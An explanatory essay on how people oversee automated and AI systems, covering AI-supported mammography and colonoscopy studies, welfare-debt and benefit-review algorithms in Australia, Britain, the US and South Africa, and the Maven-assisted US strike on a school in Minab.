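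The radiologists used their own judgment alongside the software. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled only 14% of those with a score of 10. In the full trial, they recalled 39% of the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. A radiologist can check a mark fairly easily by looking at the marked spot. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts this with a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests, though the trial did not test this, that the physicians could not easily tell when the model was right because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

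How hospitals use the AI also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary that combined AI with a single radiologist's reading differently from MASAI and found only 4 to 5% more cancers than double reading. An older generation of detection software, which also marked suspicious spots, raised false alarms too much to justify its use in screening. But the software in these studies differed too, so they do not show that MASAI's procedure explains its better results.

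MASAI also cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of one or two readers. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms, which will allow a comparison of how radiologists read similar images with and without it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that AI helped radiologists, but not that radiologists with AI do better than the AI alone. Gommers, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, says the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

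### The 65 extra cancers

Over the whole follow-up, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

The 76 extra detections with AI came with only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those that appear between screenings. If the AI had only found cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, there would have been about 76 fewer. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening or later. Finding those early may save lives, but some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms and the women had unnecessary treatment.

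The evidence from the types of cancer detected is mixed. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI did not detect more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and that it found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 compared with 6). But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, which usually grows slowly (from 67 to 100).

Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figure, because every harmless cancer found at screening counts as a correct detection. Even if all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%, still above the control group's 73.8%.

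The next screening round should help show whether the AI mainly found cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round, and especially fewer large ones. The researchers plan to study this. Deaths from breast cancer, the outcome that matters most, were not an endpoint of the trial. Measuring an effect on them would take more women and many more years.

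The result also comes from one version of one program, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly very experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. Studies elsewhere had similar results, but their evidence is weaker because they did not assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and reading workload fell by a third.

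Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. The trial recruited for only 20 months, so it provides little evidence of how radiologists will read mammograms after years of using software that is usually right. Lång and colleagues warned in 2023 that good results could lead to over-reliance.

### Radiologists who saw wrong ratings

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong. In Sánchez's account, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating supposedly from a new AI system, which the researchers had in fact made up. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

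| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of wrong ratings that radiologists caught. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice the share that the inexperienced ones did, but still missed over half. Each of the three groups also changed roughly a fifth of the correct ratings to wrong ones. Over the 40 mammograms, the supposed AI was right 70% of the time. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every rating. Very experienced ones were right about 71% of the time, barely better than the supposed AI.

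These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. Nearly a third of the suggested ratings were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment also did not test the same radiologists on the same images unaided, so part of the drop could reflect harder images. Radiologists can also agree with a suggested rating more directly than with the risk scores and marks used in MASAI.

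A cancer that the AI fails to flag is a more relevant danger for MASAI, because a low score removes the second reader and leads the first to expect no cancer. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers made more errors of omission when they used it, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Such losses may well have occurred in MASAI too, but the AI's help with other cancers outweighed them.

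People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Ordinary double reading carries the same risk, because in MASAI the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Replacing the second reader with software may therefore replace one source of bias with another.

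Training does not eliminate over-reliance. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received flawed suggestions from a language model reasoned worse than those who received good ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

### Colonoscopists without their AI

Besides giving wrong advice while in use, AI may erode the skills people need when it is off, which is also the worry with pilots who rarely fly by hand. In medicine, most of the direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

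Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use such software, comparing colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

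The study was not randomised, and Sánchez notes that the season or the mix of patients could have changed between the two periods. Doctors may also have used the AI on different kinds of patients once they had it, which would change who was left in the group without it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over many years, so experienced doctors may instead have paid less attention because they had grown used to the AI pointing things out.

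Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, ran a later test in Norway and found no loss. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
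| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the less experienced doctors had kept almost none of their gain. Their unadjusted average suggests they kept some of it, but only because the three with the lowest detection rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval. A fall of that size is therefore unlikely among these Norwegian doctors, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

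Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients while researchers measured their unaided work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, though doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

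Doctors' unaided skill may matter little to a hospital that uses AI in every colonoscopy, since its patients get the aided detection rate. It still matters when the software fails, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, and when the AI misses something that only the doctor could find.

Like the Polish doctors, MASAI's radiologists switched between working with and without AI. They rolled a die before each session to choose which group's mammograms to read, so about half their sessions were without AI. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, the control group's detection rate would have been lower than normal and the 29% gain would be too high. There is no sign of this, as the control group's rate was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial. But the radiologists also got regular practice without AI because of the die, and a hospital that uses the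 software for every mammogram would have to schedule that practice.

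## Welfare debts and benefit checks

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, whatever risk score the software gave it. The Australian government relied much more on automation in 2015, when it began raising debts against welfare recipients without an official examining each case. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran until November 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later made 57 recommendations.

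### How Robodebt raised a debt

Australians on unemployment or student payments report their earnings every fortnight, and the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Some people report too little, by mistake or on purpose. Employers also tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the year. Comparing the two records by computer was not new, as Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out. But officials used to investigate a mismatch, getting payslips from the employer if necessary, before deciding that the person owed anything.

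Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, sent the person a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system spread their annual earnings evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. The scheme shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

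According to the inquiry's overview, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching employment income. An official may take hours to investigate a mismatch, while an automatic letter costs almost nothing, so the department could pursue far more people. But the government would save this money only if people actually owed the debts. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department to test.

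### Two people with the same averaged debt

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits for the other 13, when they have no income. They report all of this correctly and owe nothing. Averaging divides their $26,000 in earnings by the year's 26 fortnights and assigns $1,000 to each, including the 13 in which they earned nothing.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified version of the real rules, a benefit of $550 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, so someone earning $1,000 a fortnight loses $450 and receives $100. By that calculation, the person got $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so the department demands $5,850 of the $7,150 it paid.

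A second person also earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, but claims the full benefit in those same fortnights and hides the work.

| | Claims only when out of work | Claims while secretly working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real earnings per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $2,000 |
| Earnings assigned by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefits received | $7,150 | $7,150 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |
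| Money really owed | $0 | $7,150 |

The honest person and the dishonest one both get a bill for $5,850, which is $1,300 less than the dishonest one owes. No calculation based on the annual total could tell them apart, but their payslips could.

Averaging is accurate when earnings are steady. An expert witness to the inquiry explains on the blog Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so a student who finishes a course in November and starts a job in January studies and works in the same tax year. Money magazine cites University of Queensland researchers who found that the system could not handle differences in how the two databases spelt an employer's name. A job that someone had declared could then appear to be undeclared.

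Robodebt used no machine learning. A clerk doing the same division on paper would get the same wrong answer. The fault was the policy of treating an average as proof of a debt, and automation let the department repeat it hundreds of thousands of times. Having an official approve each debt would not have helped much if the official saw only the averaged figure. The old system protected people because somebody collected evidence about individual fortnights.

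### The warnings and the final bill

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that the department passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. But Social Services did raise the need for a change in the law in January and February 2015, and a January brief to the Human Services Minister, Marise Payne, mentioned a possible need for one. The government went ahead that year without changing the law.

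By the end of 2016, the scheme was facing heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no court considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, shortly before the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid.

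By then, the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020, the government agreed to refund about $721 million that people had already paid and to cancel the remaining debts. It also settled a class action for $112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million. The scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion, but the government ended up returning what it had collected and agreeing to pay $587 million more, not counting staff and legal costs. Some of the 400,000 people probably had been overpaid, but averaging could not identify them.

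Some of the harm was not financial. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". According to the broadcaster SBS, the Commission did not propose a special compensation scheme, which it thought would be too complex, and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone.

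The Royal Commission wanted future automated decisions to come with a clear route to review, a plain explanation on the department's website, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. Publication might well have stopped Robodebt early, since anyone who has had irregular work can see that dividing a year's income by 26 doesn't show what a person earned in each fortnight. It would do less to expose the faults of a machine-learning model, or of the AI agents that some governments now plan to use for public services, because neither follows a short list of rules.

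### Choosing whom to review in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that 9.7% of its spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, was overpaid in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Since 2022, department staff have checked whether existing claims are correct through Targeted Case Reviews. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review.

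The department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. This includes an estimate of how much more it would have overpaid if reviewers had not corrected the errors. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) puts savings up to March 2025 at £1,168 million, of which £587 million was for payments that would have fallen due later. Counting future overpayments is reasonable, since some would have gone on for years, but the total depends heavily on how long the department assumes they would have lasted. The total also does not deduct the reviewers' pay, and because it covers the whole programme since 2022, it does not show what the new model adds.

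Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, point out that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. According to the department's own data, staff had reviewed 1,149,940 claims by March 2025 and found errors in 243,600, leaving about 906,000 reviews that found none. Some of the errors were underpayments, so a review can also help the claimant.

The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the programme grew. The third-year rate is lower than the 24% that the department found when it checked a random sample of claims for its annual statistics. Taken at face value, these figures imply that choosing claims at random would have found errors more often. The department replies that the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. This is a fair objection, and comparing the money found per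 review would be more informative.

The low share is also the best argument for the model. If the model doubled the share to 40%, the department could find the 187,800 errors it found in 2024–25 with about 470,000 reviews instead of 924,000, and the number of reviews that found no error would fall from about 736,000 to 282,000. The trial ought to show whether the model can do this.

### What an earlier model did

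The department already uses a model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. It sends risky requests to an official, who decides whether to pay. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged different groups and how often officials then refused the request:

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Refused once flagged |
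| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times as often | 1.21 times as often |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest failure is with people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them nearly three times as often, although officials were much less likely to refuse their flagged requests. The evidence on non-UK nationals is more open to argument. Officials refused about the same share of flagged requests from them as from UK nationals, so by that measure the model was equally accurate for both. But the share of applicants whom the model flagged and officials then approved was at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. People disagree about which of these two rates a fair model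 should equalise.

The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier tools also flagged disabled people disproportionately. This model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than others, though reporting an illness is not the same as being legally disabled. The department had enough data on only one legally protected characteristic, age, so it could not have detected any unfairness by race or sex.

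A wrong flag from this model does limited damage, because the typical delay for an approved request is one day. The benefit is also small. Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, in a letter to Parliament (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department lent £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. Schofield added that better controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud.

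One part of the design is worth copying. Officials do not see the risk score or know that the model sent them the request, and the department mixes in some requests that the model rated as low risk. Officials therefore cannot defer to the machine, as a radiologist who sees a high score might. Checking the low-risk requests may also reveal fraud that the model misses.

### Why selection matters even when a person decides

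The department has told critics of the new model that its staff will always make the decision on a selected case. Dame Sarah Healey, who now runs the department, said the trial would operate under existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The department keeps some of the selection criteria secret, which it says is necessary to protect the benefit system. Data-protection law in Europe limits decisions made solely by machines, so agencies also have a legal reason to leave the final decision to a person.

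Claimants selected for a review have to answer questions, produce evidence and worry about losing income even before anyone decides their case. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had gone through a review and concluded that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. The interviews can show what goes wrong, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it happens.

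Selection also determines whose mistakes are found. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each have errors in 10% of claims, and the department reviews 2,000 randomly chosen claims from the first group and 500 from the second. Thorough staff will find about 200 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. Every decision may be correct, yet people in the first group are four times as likely to have to repay money. If engineers then train a model on the raw number of errors found, it will rate the first group as riskier and send even more of its members for review. Random checks across all claims can correct this, so they are worth keeping however accurate the model seems.

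Staff can clear someone whom the model wrongly flagged, but they cannot correct a claim they never see, and a model that searches for overpayments will not find people who receive too little. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion in 2024–25 because they had not reported a change in their circumstances, such as a worsening disability.

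Human decisions also do not prevent mass errors when staff follow a bad rule. The committee reports that the department wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid because its guidance was flawed, and pursued some of them for debts. The department expects to spend about two years reviewing 200,000 cases to find everyone affected. This error resembles Robodebt more closely than anything the machine-learning models are known to have done.

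### American states and food-stamp errors

American states, threatened with federal penalties for food-stamp errors, are buying AI for much the same purpose. According to the radio programme Marketplace, they are spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out. Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor* that the state's legislative leaders set aside $4 million for one such contract.

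Michigan uses AI to review more SNAP cases, but States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes unease about the state's past failures with automation. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's computer system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

Checking a claim before payment is kinder than Robodebt's approach because the family does not spend money that it later has to repay. But the official error rate leaves out families who were wrongly refused, so a state could lower its rate with a tool that makes caseworkers turn down more doubtful claims. Advocates see little evidence of safeguards around the new systems, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

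Before buying a product, a state could run it on files that its auditors have already re-examined and count how many known errors it finds and how many false ones it adds. The state could also run it on refused applications to see whether it protects families as well as budgets. The time needed for both tests would be small compared with the cost of a bad contract.

### When the bank check is final

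In October 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began requiring banks to flag the accounts of benefit claimants who may have too much in savings or may have stayed abroad too long. According to the department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, a flag does not indicate wrongdoing, and officials investigate further where necessary. South Africa gave its bank checks much more power.

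South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. Rules introduced in April 2022 made applicants apply online and had a computer check their bank accounts and government databases. If the two disagreed, the bank check prevailed, according to the High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The court attributed the fall to stricter criteria, including a lower income limit, so the figures do not show how many people the automated check wrongly refused.

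In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that South Africa's benefit check could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. Australia's Robodebt averaged a year's wages across fortnights, including those without work, while the South African check could treat a single deposit as regular income. In both countries, anyone could easily have corrected the error by asking the person about the money.

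South African applicants had little chance to explain, because they could not submit new evidence on appeal. Critics of the system cite a 99% rejection rate for appeals, according to allAfrica (2026). That rate is poor evidence of whether the first decisions were right, because an appeal that considers only the original information will usually produce the same result. The government's lawyers conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

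In January 2025, the High Court ruled against the online-only applications, the bank verification and the database checks, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case. The court also required the government to let people present new evidence on appeal, according to *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken. The government's appeal against the judgment came before the Supreme Court of Appeal in Bloemfontein on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026).

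## Military targeting and the Minab school strike

Robodebt and South Africa's bank check went wrong because officials treated poor records as proof. An outdated record also appears to have led the United States to destroy a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran. US forces were using an AI-based system called Maven to help choose targets, and people still disagree about how much the software contributed to the mistake.

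### What Maven does before a commander approves a strike

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which is named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major AI programme. The system combines more than 150 sources of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Air Force Times reports that these include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals.

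Maven works in the first three of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. It gathers data into one display, analyses them by using image recognition to classify what the sensors have picked up, and helps staff choose by listing and ranking possible targets and recommending weapons. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging within this one program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. Targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders then review the plan, and a launch crew fires only after a commander approves, so Maven is a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

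Press accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents, and that such models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The difference matters for oversight because a lawyer who receives a finished justification has to look for flaws in it, and people tend to do that kind of checking badly.

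Albergotti also points out that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. A naval base is a fixed target, and the US has built up its lists of fixed targets over decades.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known efficiency claim for Maven is that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the system, performed comparably to the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats this claim from a 2024 report by a Georgetown University research centre. It describes the change as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but going from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold cut in staff.

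The comparison counts only some of the people involved in targeting. Albergotti mentions thousands of others who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build the target lists. Twenty people can work quickly only if somebody has kept those lists correct, and a faster targeting cell uses more of the list. The comparison also leaves out how many targets each cell got right.

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. With error rates that high, anyone using Maven for speed would have had to check its output closely. The software has had two years of development since then, so the figures are best read as a record of its past performance.

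In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its outputs carried a confidence rating of 90%. Anyone who used that rating to decide which outputs to check would have checked far too few.

Fixed military sites should be easier to recognise than camouflaged vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are hidden, but that it works well on targets in the open. The difficulty in Minab was establishing who used the building, not recognising it. A program could identify a two-storey building there perfectly without detecting that the navy had left and a school now occupied it.

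### How a school stayed on the target list

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A wall went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

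People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that an American intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The analyst wrote a remark in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the remark never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected its entry.

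That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated database called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began to update several thousand old target records for the country, and the most important ones took more than a year. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, says he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs even in 2017.

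In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site, which was still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven along with other possible targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave this account to the Los Angeles Times and said that much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, had taken several minutes.

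US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had chosen many of these in advance, so nobody had to approve targets at that rate, but the demand for so many at once left less time to examine each one.

Several safeguards might still have caught the error:

- **Warnings in the databases.** Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources say they did so for speed.
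- **Target vetting.** Under American doctrine, a commander may order an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. This step is optional. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it before the opening day of a war. Centcom did review its targets, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether that included the optional step.
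- **Civilian-harm staff.** Specialists who map the civilians around a target had come to review such sites routinely, although no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site.
- **The no-strike list.** The Pentagon keeps a list of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former official in one of the offices that Hegseth cut, says that staff knew the list was out of date and that the cuts stopped the work of updating it.

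Only the database warnings and the no-strike list could have worked without someone ordering an additional review. Cohen's sources say commanders overrode the warnings, and Bryant says the list was unreliable.

### The strike and the number of dead

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, teachers heard at about 9:40 that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. One father picked up his son, drove to a supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The Los Angeles Times reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify how many weapons struck the building.

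Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out.

| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian state media, in the Associated Press | 168 | – |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen's report | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars, in the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
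| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The count by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, is the most reliable because it identifies the victims by name. It lists 157 people: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Cohen's figure of 168 children is hard to reconcile with that list and may come from confusing the number of children with the total number of deaths.

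Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered an investigation in March and appointed a general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted his findings in April. Centcom was still reviewing them in the summer. The Pentagon had not published them by late September, and there is no sign that it has since. By contrast, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

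The military also held back a review that normally follows a notable strike. Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week and found that the US was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the intelligence about a strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but another of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at the same time.

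President Trump said in June that he did not think the US was to blame for the strike. In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that it might never be possible to say what happened.

### What is known about the part AI played

Because the report is still secret, most of what the public knows about Maven's role comes from unnamed officials. Satellite images and public records establish that the building was a school and that anyone who checked could have found this out. Several news organisations and a United Nations inquiry have independently concluded that American missiles hit it. Strong evidence also shows that Centcom used Maven heavily in the war. In its public reply to questions about Minab, Palantir disputed only that its software was at fault.

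The most direct evidence of over-reliance comes from the officials who told the Los Angeles Times in September that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission, because they took the absence of a flag as a sign that the record was sound, although the software came with no assurance that it would raise one.

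This account is plausible, but it relies on people who may want to spread the blame, and it is hard to reconcile with Cohen's. His sources say that warnings appeared and commanders ignored them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the databases but staff working in Maven never saw them, or if different people made the two mistakes. The published report would have to show which screens displayed a warning and who was looking at them.

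It is also unknown whether Maven ranked the site higher than a human planner would have, whether Claude handled any document about it, and how long anyone looked at the target before approving it. The answers would show whether AI changed the outcome or only passed on an error already in the database.

The reason for the strike is in some doubt. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that UN investigators believe the US acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it. American officials have referred to an old record of a naval facility. The two accounts are compatible, since an old record could have made a false report about a commander more believable, but no published source connects them. The UN mission concluded that the US had been reckless and that the attack was a war crime.

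### Old records, haste and the case for more automation

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. On this view, AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a program can compare old and new images or search the internet far faster than an analyst can. The strongest evidence for this view emerged later, in the report of the analyst's 2019 remark. The record stayed wrong through years of peace, although staff looked at the building several times without wartime time pressure.

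But the officials who spoke in September blamed a series of smaller failures, including haste and reliance on Maven. A wrong database record does harm only when someone acts on it, and the rush made that more likely. Shanahan, who helped bring AI into American targeting, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder.

The command could have done a basic check of every target. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a fixed site with a recent satellite image and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. The half-hour is a guess, and a full update like the one staff carried out for North Korea takes much longer. But a quick look would probably have been enough to find a school with a website and a painted playground. The command had time for this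 if it was willing to strike fewer sites on the first day or start checking earlier.

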